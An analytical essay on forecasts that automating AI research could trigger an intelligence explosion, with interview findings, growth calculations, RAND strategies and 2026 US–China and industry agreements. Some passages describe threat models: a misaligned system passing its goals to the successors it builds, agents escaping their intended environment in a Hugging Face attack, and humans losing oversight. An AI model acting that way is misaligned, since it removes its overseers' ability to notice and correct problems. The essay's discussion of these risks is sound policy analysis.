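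Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. The definition they heard makes these answers harder to interpret. It describes each AI system building a better successor, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth", but if each round is faster and better than the one before, growth is super-exponential.

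Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher said that a model good at coding is already most of the way to automating AI research. A PhD student replied, in effect, that coding is the easy part, because nobody can tell in advance which research idea will transform a field. Fifteen participants made a similar distinction between having ideas and carrying them out.

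Participants also discussed who would get to use such systems. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. (This does not match the paper's abstract, which reports that 17 of 25 expected more internal use.) Participants thought companies would keep models private mainly to avoid helping competitors, and would release them mainly because they need revenue to satisfy investors. If companies do keep these models to themselves, public models will increasingly understate the leaders' advantage. Six participants worried about concentrated power, and one of them thought the first to automate AI research might control its future permanently.

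### How earlier forecasts fared

Experts have often underestimated how soon AI would pass specific tests. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers gave even odds that AI would write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so in late 2022. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. AI reached that standard in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

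Opinions can also shift quickly. The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier in AI Impacts' 2023 survey than in its 2022 survey.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion have sometimes been too early. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, AI automates coding and reaches superintelligence in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that in December 2025 the group moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, based on a new model. Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his own forecast had been later than 2027 even when he published it.

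Short forecasts were back in the news within a year. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published on 19 November, reports that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put it a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He considers AI already superintelligent at mathematics in many ways, though it can still lack common sense. He thinks persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity are the skills to watch for danger. Paul Christiano's warning of a takeover within three years also came that November.

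A forecaster who correctly predicts test results can still be wrong about what follows. Anyone can check a prediction about an Olympiad medal, because the medal is clearly defined and awarded on a known date. No such test exists for superintelligence, so in late 2027 Turner and his critics could disagree about whether it had arrived.

### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a joint warning with calculations. It examines whether AI could soon compress years of its own progress into months or less. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action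 may close* (Stan, 2026).

Chan and colleagues tentatively expect that by mid-2028, if METR's recent trend continues, AI will complete research projects that take people months. They also estimate that an automated workforce could match 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. This is because OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 to do a researcher's day of work.

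To estimate how fast software would improve, they use the same growth equation as other models of software progress. They average estimates from three fields of AI to set λ, the return to extra research effort, at 1.40 and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

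A λ of 1.40 looks too high, because Jones's model allows at most 1. If λ were 0.7 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. For two of the three fields, the range of estimates includes values at which progress would slow down. The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research and never runs short of data or computing power for experiments.

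Chan and colleagues say that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, perhaps in cyberspace. They don't calculate how much a lead would grow, but it can be worked out from their equation. If a rival follows the same path three months behind, the leader's software is 1.6 times as good when the explosion begins and about 11 times as good once progress is ten times as fast. The claim that such a gap would be decisive rests on judgement, because software quality is not the same as military strength. The reasoning is that checks on power work only while nobody can plan and act far better than everyone else. The bargaining models predict that a rival that expects to lose those checks might act first.

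They worry about control for two reasons. As people do less of the research, they lose the chance to notice problems and the skill to fix them. A system with the wrong goals could also pass those goals to the successors it helps build. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can leave the environment their developers intended, which is part of this danger, but it is not evidence that an AI system has corrupted its successor.

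They also explain why faster progress could favour attackers even if defenders have equally good AI. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

The 22 researchers acknowledge several doubts. AI might become superhuman at cyberattacks and mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything else, which would give society more time. Even if AI is generally superhuman, experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back new technology. AI could also speed up safety research, and new capabilities could spread widely enough to preserve the balance of power. News coverage was sometimes less careful. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) first writes that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, then adds that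 the researchers consider one far from certain.

They first propose that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide spending between people and computing. Independent auditors might work inside the companies, much as US nuclear inspectors are stationed at power plants. Governments would also develop ways to slow automated research. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, calls one of these a "speed limit" in its summary *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* To lower the risk of war, states could share reports of incidents, negotiate limits and say in advance when they would try to stop a rival. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse the power to slow research by slowing every company except its favourite.

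The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed a year earlier foresaw some of the difficulties. They disagreed about fixed "red lines" that would trigger a strong response. A line precise enough to enforce, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger, while a line such as "autonomous self-improvement" is too vague to check. Almost all favoured more transparency.

### RAND's plan to keep options open

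In September, RAND, an American research institute that advises the government, published a strategy for the United States to follow while it does not know how AI will develop. Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*. The researchers compare seven strategies.

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programmes |
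| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence in a group that includes China |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, test independently and get ready to absorb accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
| Continuity of society | Build self-sustaining settlements to survive if all else fails |
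| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to produce safety along the way |

A government's best strategy depends on how close the danger is, whether people and AI can coexist, and whether countries can restrain themselves or suppress each other's programmes. It also depends on whether one country can gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the United States could gain and keep such an advantage, acting alone might make sense. If the technology spreads too easily, no country can use it to dictate terms.

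RAND proposes "Freedom of Action", which means spending now to keep as many of these choices open as possible. The government would develop ways to monitor AI at home and abroad, technology to verify treaties, and emergency plans. It would also modernise its security agencies and invest in AI safety. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, another RAND paper (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), likewise calls for a security system that keeps competing powers stable enough for the rest of the work to happen.

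This is a sensible precaution, but some of the options interfere with others. Preparing to suppress a rival's AI programme may convince the rival that no treaty will last, which would undermine the reassurance that tools for verifying a treaty provide. Clark, whose own company builds AI, thinks the United States is mostly pursuing acceleration, which he compares to improving a car's engine while neglecting its seatbelts and brakes.

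A third group at RAND thinks the belief in a winner-takes-all race is itself dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking it. In the podcast episode RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger adds that rivals may misread each other because they react to what they expect AI to do later. This happened before 1914, when German generals acted on forecasts of Russian strength.

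### What governments and companies have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The agreement set the next exchange for November at the latest, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its own statement, China called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

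An incident channel could help with one cause of war, because a government whose networks fail could quickly ask whether the other side had attacked. It does much less about the commitment problem, because the agreement doesn't limit either country's computing power or research, and a country that falls behind has as much to fear as before.

Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors could supply some of the information that Chan and colleagues want, but the accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI and does not cover foreign companies.

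Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they progress, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. That step is the only one of the three that a company can take alone, and it need not slow anyone down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

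### Would slowing down give away the lead?

The usual objection to pacing AI development is that a rival would use the time to catch up. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal argues that the United States should protect its lead over China with rules that support innovation and close ties to the leading companies. He thinks heavy-handed government intervention would slow progress and make foreigners trust American technology less. He also says that superintelligence is not inevitable.

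In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticizes the AI race but agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger without demonstrating it. In his view, Amodei would need to explain how a slightly better model leads to military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would matter so little. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

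The longer American AI companies paused development, the more of their lead they would lose. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap is a fair measure of the American lead, a pause of a few weeks would use up a small part of it, and a pause of a year would use up all of it. A company that paused alone would lose its lead sooner, because its nearest American rivals are closer behind.

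RAND describes the choice between the two countries as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each races because it fears what the other would do with a decisive edge. Suppose winning alone is worth 1 to a country, slowing down together is worth 0.5 to each, and a disaster is worth 0. If racing alone carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, it is worth 0.8, so each country races even if it expects the other to slow down. If the risk is above 50 percent, racing alone is worth less than 0.5, and a country that trusts its rival to slow down will slow down too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding risks such as misuse and misaligned AI to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

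Each country would still need to verify that the other had slowed down. In the example, a country that slows down alone gets nothing, however high the risk, so verification is useful even to a government that already fears a disaster.

### What insiders know and what they want

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two views of AI's current role in research. Some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Outsiders can't easily tell which view is right because, as the report notes, almost all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Laboratory researchers who work with unreleased models every day may therefore know things that published measurements don't show.

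The same people have a financial reason to believe in fast progress. A startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and a coming intelligence explosion is a good story to tell investors. People who already expect an intelligence explosion are also more likely to join a laboratory. At least five of the 22 researchers behind the September warning hold posts at companies that develop AI.

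An executive's warning that people could lose control of AI is somewhat more credible than a boast about capability, because it invites regulation, which most companies would prefer to avoid. But an executive may also want rules that bind competitors. Academics face pressures too. One professor told Field and colleagues that in academia, people who don't criticise seem not to know enough, and another participant said that anyone who raises the subject risks looking like a crackpot.

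Expert opinions are also less independent than they seem. Several of the 25 interviewees cited METR's time horizons, and Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the same measurements. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to real research, many forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

Insiders' views deserve the most weight on what their models can do now and what is slowing their research. But training large models doesn't give them special knowledge of whether a rival government would bargain, copy or attack. The September paper warns that rivals might strike first, citing *Superintelligence Strategy*, which was written by an AI safety researcher, Google's former chief executive and the head of Meta's AI laboratory.
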